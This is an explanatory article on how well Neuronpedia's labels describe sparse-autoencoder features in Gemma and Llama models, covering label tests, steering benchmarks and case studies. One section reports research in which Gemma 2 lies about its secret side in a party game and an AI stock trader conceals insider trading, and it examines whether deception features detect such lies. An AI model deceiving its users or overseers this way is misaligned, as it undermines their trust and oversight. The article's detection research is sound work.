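| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20, 16k | 21% | 40% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31, 16k | 28% | 49% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10, 131k | 38% | 44% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22, 131k | 16% | 19% | 38% |

On the 9B model, between 30% and 37% of default labels failed the easier test, meaning that sentences written to fit the label did no better than sentences about something else. A label can fail because it is false or too broad, because the feature has no pattern, or because the feature needs more context than one sentence provides, so this range is not an error rate.

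The Claude column helps to separate these. The features are the same in both columns, so the rise from 21% to 40% at layer 20 must come from better labels. Many of those features evidently had a pattern that the default label missed or blurred. At layer 22 of the 27B model, a stronger explainer made hardly any difference, so the problem there probably lies more with the features. That layer is about halfway through the model, like layer 31 in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers' own explainer also did worse halfway through the 9B model than at the layers on either side, so labels may be less reliable in the middle of a model.

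People had trouble with the default labels too. Three annotators each saw the labels of 50 features and, for each feature, two texts with similar meanings, only one of which made the feature fire. With Neuronpedia's default labels, they picked the right text for 31 features on average, compared with 25 expected from guessing. That is about the score they would get if they could tell from the label for 12 features and guessed on the other 38. With Claude's labels, they got nearly 41 right. The paper doesn't specify which model the features came from.

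### "Web development" and "third-person verbs"

Two cases in *SAEExplainer* show how a label can sound right and still fail. In one, Neuronpedia's label for feature 1943 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, in the 16k dictionary, is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence about a button in an HTML template fits that label, but the feature's activation on it was zero. An explainer trained by He and colleagues described the feature as references to the Dart programming language and its core library. A sentence written from that description gave an activation of 135.5, above the stored maximum of 80.6.

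The default label names the general subject of the examples, but the feature responds to only a small part of that subject. The label isn't exactly false, since people do write apps in Dart, but anyone who used feature 1943 to find web pages in a collection of texts would miss most of them.

In the other case, a stronger explainer, GPT-5, still produced a misleading label. The feature is number 31936 in a 32k dictionary at layer 15 of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 labelled it "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence with several such verbs (an analyst checks figures, signs a report and sends it) did not activate it. The feature appears to fire on the word "Hates" in film titles. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label was true of the examples, but GPT-5 had generalised from one word to thousands.

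Overly broad labels are the more common complaint. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) describe them as a general weakness of automatic labelling, along with labels that miss a feature's second meaning. A feature that fires only in phrases such as "don't stop", for example, might be labelled simply "stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific. The label "web development" might suit a feature in a small dictionary but be too broad for one that covers only the Dart programming language.

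Even good labels can be too broad. Meng and colleagues looked at features in a 262k dictionary at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. One is labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest token is always "forever". Another is labelled "energetic social activities and atmospheres", but its strongest token is always "lively", whether the text is about a debate, a piece of music or a place. A reader would expect the first feature to fire on "permanent" and the second on "a wild party", but the examples give no evidence that they do.

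### Many features, one description

A label can describe a feature accurately but fit a hundred others equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often this happens in a public set of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, which people had labelled for a research project on circuits inside the two models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features in 18 layers.

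McCann measures the loss in bits, or yes-or-no questions. Picking out one of $N$ features takes $\log_2 N$ questions. If a label $a$ belongs to $n_a$ features, then reading it leaves $\log_2 n_a$ questions open, so the average information in a label is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information, and the labels supply 6.65. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice between about seven features. The annotators' notes include details that the labels left out. Among the "plural nouns" features, one fires in algebra, another in scientific writing and another in several languages.

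This set probably exaggerates the problem of repeated labels, because its annotators worked on many Gemma features from the same area of grammar. Features in different layers may also represent the same concept at successive stages, in which case the shared label correctly describes them.

McCann expects machine-written labels to collide at least as often, but didn't measure this. Exact repeats, at least, can be rare. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected Neuronpedia's labels for 113 features of a Gemma 3 27B dictionary and found 111 distinct labels.

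Labels that differ in wording can still be too alike to be useful. He and colleagues compared 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Among the 10% of feature pairs whose decoder directions were least alike, 15.9% had Neuronpedia default labels that ranked in the most similar 10%. With Claude's labels the figure was 6.7%, and it would be 10% if labels were unrelated to directions. One pair with dissimilar directions but similar labels was labelled "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained explainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code that creates database tables and fills them with data.

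### What top examples can't show

With feature absorption, a label can fit every example on the page but fail on some texts that aren't shown. For instance, Gemma 2 2B's "starts with S" feature, number 6510, doesn't fire on "short", and the feature for that word, number 1085, fires instead. To trace what happens to the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction in the activations that best indicates an initial S. Feature 1085's decoder direction overlaps with the probe's direction only about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does. But on "short", feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly as 6510 normally does, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

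The model also uses that component. When the researchers asked for the first letter of "short" and switched off one feature at a time, switching off feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. A label such as "the word short" would therefore correctly describe when feature 1085 fires but omit the spelling information it carries.

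The top examples for feature 6510 would look the same whether it missed one in a thousand words beginning with S or one in three. As a detector of these words, the feature has an F1 score of 0.81, which combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of S-words on which it fires). If every firing were correct, that score would mean a recall of 68%, so the feature would miss about a third of S-words.

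Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they examined. They tested Gemma Scope's 16k and 65k residual-stream dictionaries for all 26 layers of the 2B model, and none matched the probe. In sparser dictionaries, the letter features made few false alarms but missed many words, while the reverse was true in less sparse ones. Absorption also appeared in a simulation of four concepts, whose directions were all at right angles to each other, when one concept occurred only alongside another.

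### When people rely on the labels

Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They searched the 16k Gemma Scope 2 dictionary at layer 53 for features that fired disproportionately on the summaries that experts had rated highly, or on those they had rated poorly. They found 140 such features, many of them relevant to more than one criterion, for a total of 282 feature-criterion pairs. They looked up the labels only after selecting the features.

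Only 38 of the 282 pairs (13%) had a label containing a keyword from the team's list for the four criteria. Most of those matches were accidental, such as "code structure delimiters", which matched on "structure". A few labels fit, including "errors and mistakes" and "writing style, tone, and polish". The most common label topics were numbers (36 of the 140 features) and computer code (21), and 27 features had no label. In a dictionary for Qwen 3.5 at layer 31, 11% of pairs matched.

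The features themselves were informative. A simple model trained on the 42 fluency features scored 0.56 for agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Gemma's own fluency ratings scored −0.42. Part of that improvement came from learning how the experts use the rating scale, since a model trained only on Gemma's probabilities for the five possible ratings reached 0.38. But a search of the labels for "fluency" would have found almost none of these features.

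The labels could still be correct. The researchers recorded activations at the last token before Gemma gave its rating, when features for numbers should be active. A label written from examples of general text describes what the feature does in that text, but the same feature can be informative about something else in a specific task.

Labels about deception are a more serious case, because a working deception detector would be valuable. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a party game where the model secretly leads the Fascist side and the other players ask which side it is on. Lying is the easiest way to win, and Gemma 2 told the players it was a Liberal. The researchers had searched Neuronpedia for features whose labels included words like "deception" and "dishonesty", and they checked whether those features fired when Gemma 2 lied.

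The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies, and also in selected transcripts where an AI stock trader conceals insider trading. Only feature 5665, whose label concerns secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues say they used a 16k residual-stream dictionary for the instruction-tuned model. In Gemma Scope, that description points to Gemma 2 9B at layer 9, 20 or 31.

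The evidence is thin. The researchers call their findings preliminary, ran few trials per model, and prompted the model to play ruthlessly. An appendix also lists two of the inactive features as "consistently flagged", perhaps by the keyword search. Still, there is reason to expect the result, because an explainer writes "deception and betrayal" after reading texts that describe deception, and a convincing lie contains no such description. For example, "I am a Liberal" reads the same whether or not it is true. The labels may have correctly described the subject of the texts and still been useless for detecting lies.

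Sparse-autoencoder features contain information about lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a test on several kinds of lie, using features from about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 2 27B. Classifiers trained on the features detected deception about as well as classifiers trained on the raw activations. The feature-based classifiers learn which features matter from examples of honest and dishonest text, so wrong feature labels can't affect them.

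### Labels do carry information

Neuronpedia's labels are related to what the features do. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) identified 2,529 Gemma Scope features in Gemma 2 2B that fire more strongly the more a text reads like a story. They assigned each feature to the aspect of storytelling that its activations followed most closely: agency (characters who act and feel), the sequence of events, or world-building. They then tried to predict that aspect from Neuronpedia's label alone.

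A small classifier trained on the labels had an F1 score of 0.57, averaged over the three aspects, where chance is 0.33. A language model with no training on the task, which is more like a visitor reading a label for the first time, scored 0.47. Results for GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B were similar. A perfect score was probably impossible, because vivid characters, clear events and detailed settings tend to occur in the same texts, and some features must have fit more than one aspect almost equally well.

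Some labels were clearly apt. The feature labelled "sentences containing significant chronological or sequential events" did follow event sequence much more closely than the other two aspects. Other labels didn't help, such as "punctuation marks and sentence endings" for an agency feature, "end punctuation in sentences" for an event sequence feature, and "punctuation and sentence-ending cues" for a world building feature. These features may well fire on full stops, as labelled, but the labels don't explain why they fire more in stories.

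Filtering improves label quality considerably. Meng and colleagues had a language model compare each label with up to 12 examples and rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent the examples were and how specific the label was. The model then checked the label more strictly against the first eight examples. To qualify for training, a label had to fit at least seven of the eight and score at least 4 on both ratings. The team read 50 of the labels that passed and found them generally sound, a large improvement on 23 out of 200. However, the filter discarded most of the dictionary.

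A follow-up experiment gives further evidence that the surviving labels describe something real. Gemma 3 27B was trained to write a label from a feature's decoder direction, which was added to the model's activations at layer 16, without any example texts. After 48,000 training pairs, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56% of new features that had passed the strictest filter, and for 80.5% of the low-numbered ones, up from 1.2% and 2.5% before training. The judge was lenient and accepted a broader or narrower version of the same idea, and agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't prove that either label is correct. But the model could hardly have reproduced these labels from directions alone if the labels described only accidents of the example texts.

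### Checks to run on the site

Most of these tests have a version that a visitor can do by hand, with the examples and test box on the feature's page.

1. **Read the strongest token in each example, and not the topic of the passage.** Ask whether the label covers that token, given the words before it. Meng and colleagues' standard of seven in eight is a reasonable pass mark. A label like "words with subsequent context" fits almost anything, so count it as a miss.
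2. **Write ten sentences from the label before studying the examples.** Count how many reach half the highest activation on the page. Default labels for Gemma 2 9B averaged two or three out of ten, so five would be a good result.
3. **Try near misses.** *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* proposes testing labels with sentences that are close to the ones that make a feature fire. For feature 1943, that could mean the same instruction for a programmer in HTML, JavaScript and Dart.
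4. **Separate the idea from its usual words.** Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, test supposed "reasoning" features by inserting tokens into other text and having a language model look for counterexamples. A visitor could put "therefore" into a recipe, then write a short argument without any such word. If the feature fires only on the recipe, it follows the word.
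5. **Look for gaps.** List a dozen cases the label should cover, including common words that might have features of their own. If one fails, run it through the search that ranks features by token. For "short", feature 1085 should be near the top.
6. **Compare the feature with its rivals.** Search for the label's own wording, open two or three features with similar labels, and look for a text on which only one of them fires. McCann proposes a score based on the same comparison.
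7. **Use text from the actual task.** A feature meant to detect lies needs a set of real lies, and a set of similar true statements on which it should stay inactive.

If a label fails, it is worth asking the site for a new one from a stronger model and repeating the ten sentences, since this nearly doubled the hit rate on Gemma 2 9B. If the new label also fails and the examples still have nothing in common, the feature may have no nameable pattern in its input, and its promoted tokens are the next place to look.

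## What happens when you steer with a labelled feature?

Steering adds a feature's decoder direction to Gemma's activations while the model writes. With a good feature and a suitable strength, the model brings up the labelled subject in fluent sentences, but many labelled features don't have this effect. In the main benchmark, prompting the model to include a subject scored more than five times as high as steering with the feature labelled for it.

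### The steering tool

Neuronpedia's guide, *Steering*, compares the tool to Golden Gate Claude, an Anthropic demo that steered Claude towards the Golden Gate Bridge. A visitor chooses a model, then finds a feature by searching the labels or by entering its dictionary and index. A slider sets the feature's strength, and negative values suppress the feature. When the visitor sends a message, the default model replies on the left and the steered model on the right. Visitors can also steer with a vector they upload.

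The tool offers three methods. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the decoder direction, with length 1 as in Gemma Scope, $s$ the strength, and $p = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ the amount of that direction already in the activation. The guide describes the methods in words, which come to:

$$\text{simple addition:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}$$

$$\text{orthogonal decomposition:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = (\mathbf{x} - p\,\mathbf{d}) + s\,p\,\mathbf{d}$$

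$$\text{projection cap:}\quad \mathbf{x}' = (\mathbf{x} - p\,\mathbf{d}) + \min(p, s)\,\mathbf{d}$$

By default, steering simply adds the feature's direction to the model's activation. Orthogonal decomposition multiplies the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. The cap stops that part from exceeding the strength setting. Neuronpedia uses the cap in its Assistant Axis tool, which keeps a chat model in its usual assistant persona.

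Many papers instead use clamping, which sets the feature's own activation to a fixed value $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the steps. They run the autoencoder and keep its reconstruction error, replace the feature's activation $f_i$ with $\alpha$, decode, and add the error back. Everything except the one feature cancels out, which leaves

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\alpha - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

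Clamping therefore adds the full $\alpha$ where the feature is silent, but only the shortfall where it already fires.

The made-up feature A from the first section shows the difference. Its direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6), and it fires at 2.5 on the activation (2, 0.5, 1), which contains 2.2 of that direction. The table gives the amount of that direction in the activation after steering, with $s$ and $\alpha$ both set to 4.

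| Method | Token where A fires (2.2 before) | Token without it (0 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 6.2 | 4 |
| Orthogonal decomposition | 8.8 | 0 |
| Projection cap | 2.2 | 0 |
| Clamping | 3.7 | 4 |

Only simple addition and clamping can introduce a subject that the text hasn't raised. The other two act on what is already there, and orthogonal decomposition with a strength of 0 removes it completely.

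### The guide's own example

Neuronpedia prints a complete request for Gemma 2 2B. The prompt is "The most iconic structure on Earth is", and the feature is number 3124 in the layer 20 dictionary from the launch demo. The request identifies the feature only by number, so a reader has to open its page to see the label. The strength is 38.5 and the "strength multiplier" is 4. With simple addition, the tool computes

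$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (38.5 \times 4)\,\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{x} + 154\,\mathbf{d}$$

This changes a typical entry in the 2,304-entry activation by about 3.2 (154 divided by the square root of 2,304). Gemma's five remaining layers then process the altered activation. The request also fixes the random seed, so repeating it should give the same text. Changing only the multiplier, to 1, 2 or 8, gives total strengths of 38.5, 77 and 308 to compare.

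*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example of steering at different strengths, using a Gemma 2 feature that promotes "hair" (number 8827 at layer 22) and the prompt "She saw a". At a low strength, steering had no visible effect, and the model wrote about a woman in black clothes. At the best strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it wrote "hair" over and over.

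A strength that suits one feature may be useless for another, and different papers measure strength on different scales. Neuronpedia multiplies the feature's direction by the strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also multiplies by the feature's highest recorded activation, so for a feature with a maximum of 77, a setting of 2 is equivalent to a strength of 154 on Neuronpedia. *AxBench* found that raising the strength always made the model worse at following its instructions. The intended concept mostly kept getting more prominent as strength rose in later layers, but in earlier layers it became more prominent and then faded.

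### Why a label may not predict the effect

A label written from top-activating examples describes only what makes the encoder activate a feature, whereas steering by simple addition uses only the feature's decoder direction. Training partly links the two, because the direction has to help reconstruct the activations on which the feature fires. But the loss doesn't reward directions that make the model write about whatever activates the feature.

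Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. This combination suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label about business competition would describe the inputs correctly, but a visitor who steered with the feature might get text about battles. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* reports a manual check of the first 50 features in a Gemma 2 dictionary, in which 38% of the labels failed. One recurring fault was that the label described an input pattern when the feature was about predicting output.

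To measure how well labels predict steering, Gur-Arieh and colleagues strengthened one feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. They gave a language model the first feature's label and all three sets of text, and asked it to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. They adjusted the strengths so that each feature changed the model's next-token probabilities by a similar amount, which kept a set from being picked just because its feature had a larger effect on the output.

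For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with Neuronpedia's labels, which gpt-4o-mini had written from examples. It was right 56.5% of the time with labels that gpt-4o-mini wrote from the feature's promoted tokens, and 54.9% with labels based on the tokens whose scores rose or fell most when the researchers strengthened the feature. Assuming the judge guessed whenever it didn't recognise the match, it recognised about 24% of features from Neuronpedia's labels and 35% from the promoted-token labels. Output-based labels are better for steering, but a single label, whether based on examples or outputs, still failed for most features.

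Labels written from examples were better at predicting what makes a feature fire, and combining both kinds gave the best results on both tests. The best labels reached about 66% on the steering test for residual-stream features, but only 45–50% for MLP features. The researchers think the MLP scores may be lower because each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually.

They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 Gemma Scope features. The labels were similar for 41 features, and for another 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. For 23 more, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. The sample included only features whose labels had passed both tests, so unrelated pairs are probably more common in the full dictionary.

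### Features that react and features that act

Arad and colleagues give each feature two scores based on its 20 most promoted tokens. The input score is the share of its strongest firings that land on one of those tokens. The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model likely to write one. To compute it, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the feature turned up, and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens among the possible next tokens. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $q$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, its value is

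$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) q$$

and the output score is the increase in $P$ over the unsteered model.

They calculated both scores for 100 random features at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were usually high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both.

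The features that are easiest to label may be the wrong ones to steer with. Feature 10662 at layer 11 fires on "engineers" and related words and has an input score of 0.756, but its output score is 0. At its best strength, which was the weakest one tried, steering with it produced text about buying shoes. Feature 10015 at layer 19 has an input score of only 0.023 but an output score of 0.734, and steering with it produced a sensible sentence about profile pictures.

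Across both models, steered continuations of up to 20 tokens averaged 0.5 to 0.6 promoted tokens. Keeping only features with an output score above 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. Some of that increase occurs because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens, so testing whether the text matches the label is more informative.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench for this kind of test. They drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for each of four Gemma Scope dictionaries, at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. They steered the chat versions of the models with the labelled features while the models answered ordinary instructions. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, used five of the instructions to choose the best strength, and scored the responses to the other five.

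A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), related to the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A fluent, relevant answer that works the concept in awkwardly ($c = 1$, $i = f = 2$) scores 1.5. The same answer without the concept scores 0, as does any answer with a zero for at least one of the three ratings.

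For comparison, the researchers also tried prompting, where another language model writes an instruction to include the concept. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a small number of added parameters on example answers containing the concept. "Difference in means" steers with the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

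| Method | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Average of all four sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Labelled Gemma Scope feature | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Gemma Scope feature chosen by detection | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

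Labelled features did beat some simple methods. Steering with the weights of a linear probe, for example, averaged 0.098.

For the last row, Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose whichever feature best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The chance that a text with the concept would score higher than one without it rose from 70% to 92%, so the dictionary often had a much better detector than the feature with the matching label. But the better detectors were slightly worse for steering, which is further evidence that a feature can be good at detecting a concept without being good at producing it.

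The comparison puts labelled features at a disadvantage, because if a label is wrong, the judge looks for a subject that the feature never represented. Prompting and the trained methods don't have this problem, since they start from the label's wording or from examples written to fit it. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the low score. But visitors who choose features by their labels face the same errors when they steer.

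### How much does choosing better features help?

Arad and colleagues reran AxBench's 9B test and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1:

| Labelled Gemma Scope features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The "2–3x" improvement in their paper is relative to the original AxBench scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the total rise was already present in the unfiltered run. The researchers suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could explain that earlier rise.

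The filtered scores are close to those of the trained methods, but they appear to leave out concepts whose features were dropped, while the scores for prompting and LoRA include every concept. The filtered scores therefore measure how well steering works when the labelled feature passes the test. In the random sample from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding related features that training split apart.

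### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with the tags people put on their own posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used 11 of its forums, including cooking, law and sports, and looked for features that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

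Researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping each feature to values from 100 to 575. For several forums, the features scored about as well on AxBench as the published LoRA baseline (around 0.6), though prompting did better. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model answered a request for "good evening" in French with "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much, which scored 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, it answered a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored 0 because it ignored the instruction.

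Tuning the strength probably contributed least to the improvement over AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say they chose the best strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose each strength, which may have helped a little.

Selection seems to matter more. Even without the output score, the chosen features steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output score from the full procedure made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit of selection must come from matching features to tags. The procedure also keeps only the best matches. Fifty pairs from each of 11 forums would be at most 550 features, or 0.4% of a 131k dictionary.

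The new labels helped too, though some of that gain comes from an easier test. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with Neuronpedia's, perhaps because "baseball" is simpler to write about than a long phrase about contexts and references. But on the rating for including the concept, the clear gap between steering and prompting with Neuronpedia's labels nearly closed with the new ones. Steering gained more than prompting on this rating, which suggests that simpler wording was not the only cause.

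The AxBench judge also scored some outputs too low. With an "ornithology" feature turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, but the judge gave the text 0 on whether it included the concept.

The same procedure did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of autoencoders, so the result may not extend beyond Gemma. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking labels than for products.

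### How reliable is it?

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B, using Neuronpedia's labels and the other set of autoencoders mentioned earlier. Some features behaved as labelled. A coffee feature changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee at a strength of 2, and removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts at −2.

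Others did not:

- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature for coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6. By 8, the grammar was breaking down.
- A feature labelled with pigeons and "airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10. It never produced a pigeon.
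- A feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". At −20, the model avoided the word "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral and used words such as "casket" instead.

These are selected cases, and the study gives no failure rate. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning for safety-critical uses. The soccer result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model chose its words partly at random and the researchers used only one fixed seed. A small push in any direction could change which sport the model picks, so the test needs several seeds. The "coff" result is more convincing because when the feature fires and how it changes the text both support the same explanation.

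*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports failure rates for features that fired more often on task prompts than on neutral ones. In a 9B model, 2.7% of these features at layer 20 could not be steered at any strength in the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36. Ronge and colleagues also found that late layers had little influence and that middle layers worked best. This seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found in late layers. The strength scale may explain part of the difference, since vectors in the residual stream tend to grow longer with depth, so steering at the same strength has less effect.

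Before steering with a feature, a visitor to Neuronpedia can test it by turning it up on the prompt "In my experience," and checking whether any of the tokens it promotes appear. Steering with a random feature at the same strength helps show whether a change is related to the label. The site allows 240 steering requests an hour, enough to try AxBench's 14 strengths on ten instructions for one feature.

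## What has public browsing contributed to research?

So far, Neuronpedia has helped researchers more with describing and checking features than with discovering them. In several studies of Gemma, researchers found features by computing a score for every feature in a dictionary, then used the site for labels, example texts or links. The main exception is circuit tracing, where people can both form and test an explanation on the site. Researchers seldom report how they first got an idea, so browsing may have prompted more work than their papers show.

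### From noticing a feature to testing it

A visitor who runs "When was Michael Jordan born?" through Gemma 2 2B might notice a feature that fires on the name. The feature could stand for basketball, or it could fire on any name Gemma knows something about. If the second guess is right, it should also fire on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", which has nothing to do with basketball, but not on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The visitor can check both in the test box in a minute.

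Even if the second guess passes, Gemma may not use the feature for anything. To find out, the visitor has to change the feature and see whether Gemma's answers change, then make an equally large change with unrelated features as a control. The steering tool can do this for a few prompts. But testing one feature and ten random ones on 100 questions each takes 1,100 requests, or more than four hours at the site's hourly limit, so most people would write a program to send them.

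Some research steps need the dictionary's weights and a private copy of the model. These include scoring every feature on thousands of texts, switching off many features at once, and editing the model so that it can't write in a feature's direction.

### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal inside Gemma that it recognises a name. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each, such as a player's birthplace. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

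They then recorded which Gemma Scope features fired on the last token of each name. If $f_j$ is the share of names on which feature $j$ fires, its score as a detector of known names is

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

and the score for unknown names is the reverse. A feature that fired on 80% of known films and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7. To find general features, the researchers calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each feature by its lowest result. They excluded features that fired on more than 2% of ordinary tokens. The best features were in the middle layers.

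In the 2B model, the top feature for known names fires on "12 Angry Men", and the top one for unknown names fires on "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist. The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As predicted, the features for unknown names fired more often on them and the features for known names less often.

To test whether the unknown-name feature causes refusals, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown names. The model normally refused to answer some of them, saying for instance that it lacked the information. With the feature turned up, it refused nearly all of them. The steering strength was about twice the length of the model's own activation vector, and a push that large might disturb the model whatever its direction. So they compared the result with ten random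 features at the same layer and strength, and they attribute the refusals to the feature itself. A second test gives better evidence of what the model does normally. They edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in the feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply.

There is less evidence on made-up answers. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, this made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9B model and Llama 3.1 8B.

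Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature on a known name reduced that attention, which would leave the model with fewer facts to use in its answer.

Neuronpedia had a small part in this. The researchers used the dictionary versions hosted on the site, but they found the features by score. The site's examples helped them describe a different feature, from an older autoencoder for the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model. That feature's activation, measured just before an answer, distinguished a right answer from a wrong one in about 73% of pairs. Its top examples on Neuronpedia include a fire whose cause was still under investigation and a patient whose condition police had not disclosed, which suggests that the feature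 represents missing information. But someone who came across the page first would probably have associated the feature with news reports, and would have had no reason to connect it with Gemma's mistakes.

### Features for stories

Liu and colleagues also began by using a score to select features. They had a language model rate about 13,500 short passages, then identified 2,529 story features in Gemma 2 2B whose activations closely followed the ratings. These are about 0.6% of the features in the 16k dictionaries for all 26 layers. The researchers then switched off all 2,529 together and compared the result with switching off each of ten random sets of the same size.

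They ran the first test on 394 human-rated passages that they had not used to choose the features. Switching off the story features made Gemma's predictions worse, and the effect was larger for more story-like passages. The correlation was 0.86, compared with an average of 0.07 for the random sets.

Next, Gemma wrote texts from paired prompts, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". Two language models rated the results from 1 to 5 on three aspects of storytelling. The table gives the average change in each rating:

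| Aspect | Story features off | Random features off |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (characters who act and feel) | −1.86 | −0.36 |
| Sequence of events | −1.40 | −0.44 |
| World-building | −1.27 | −0.36 |

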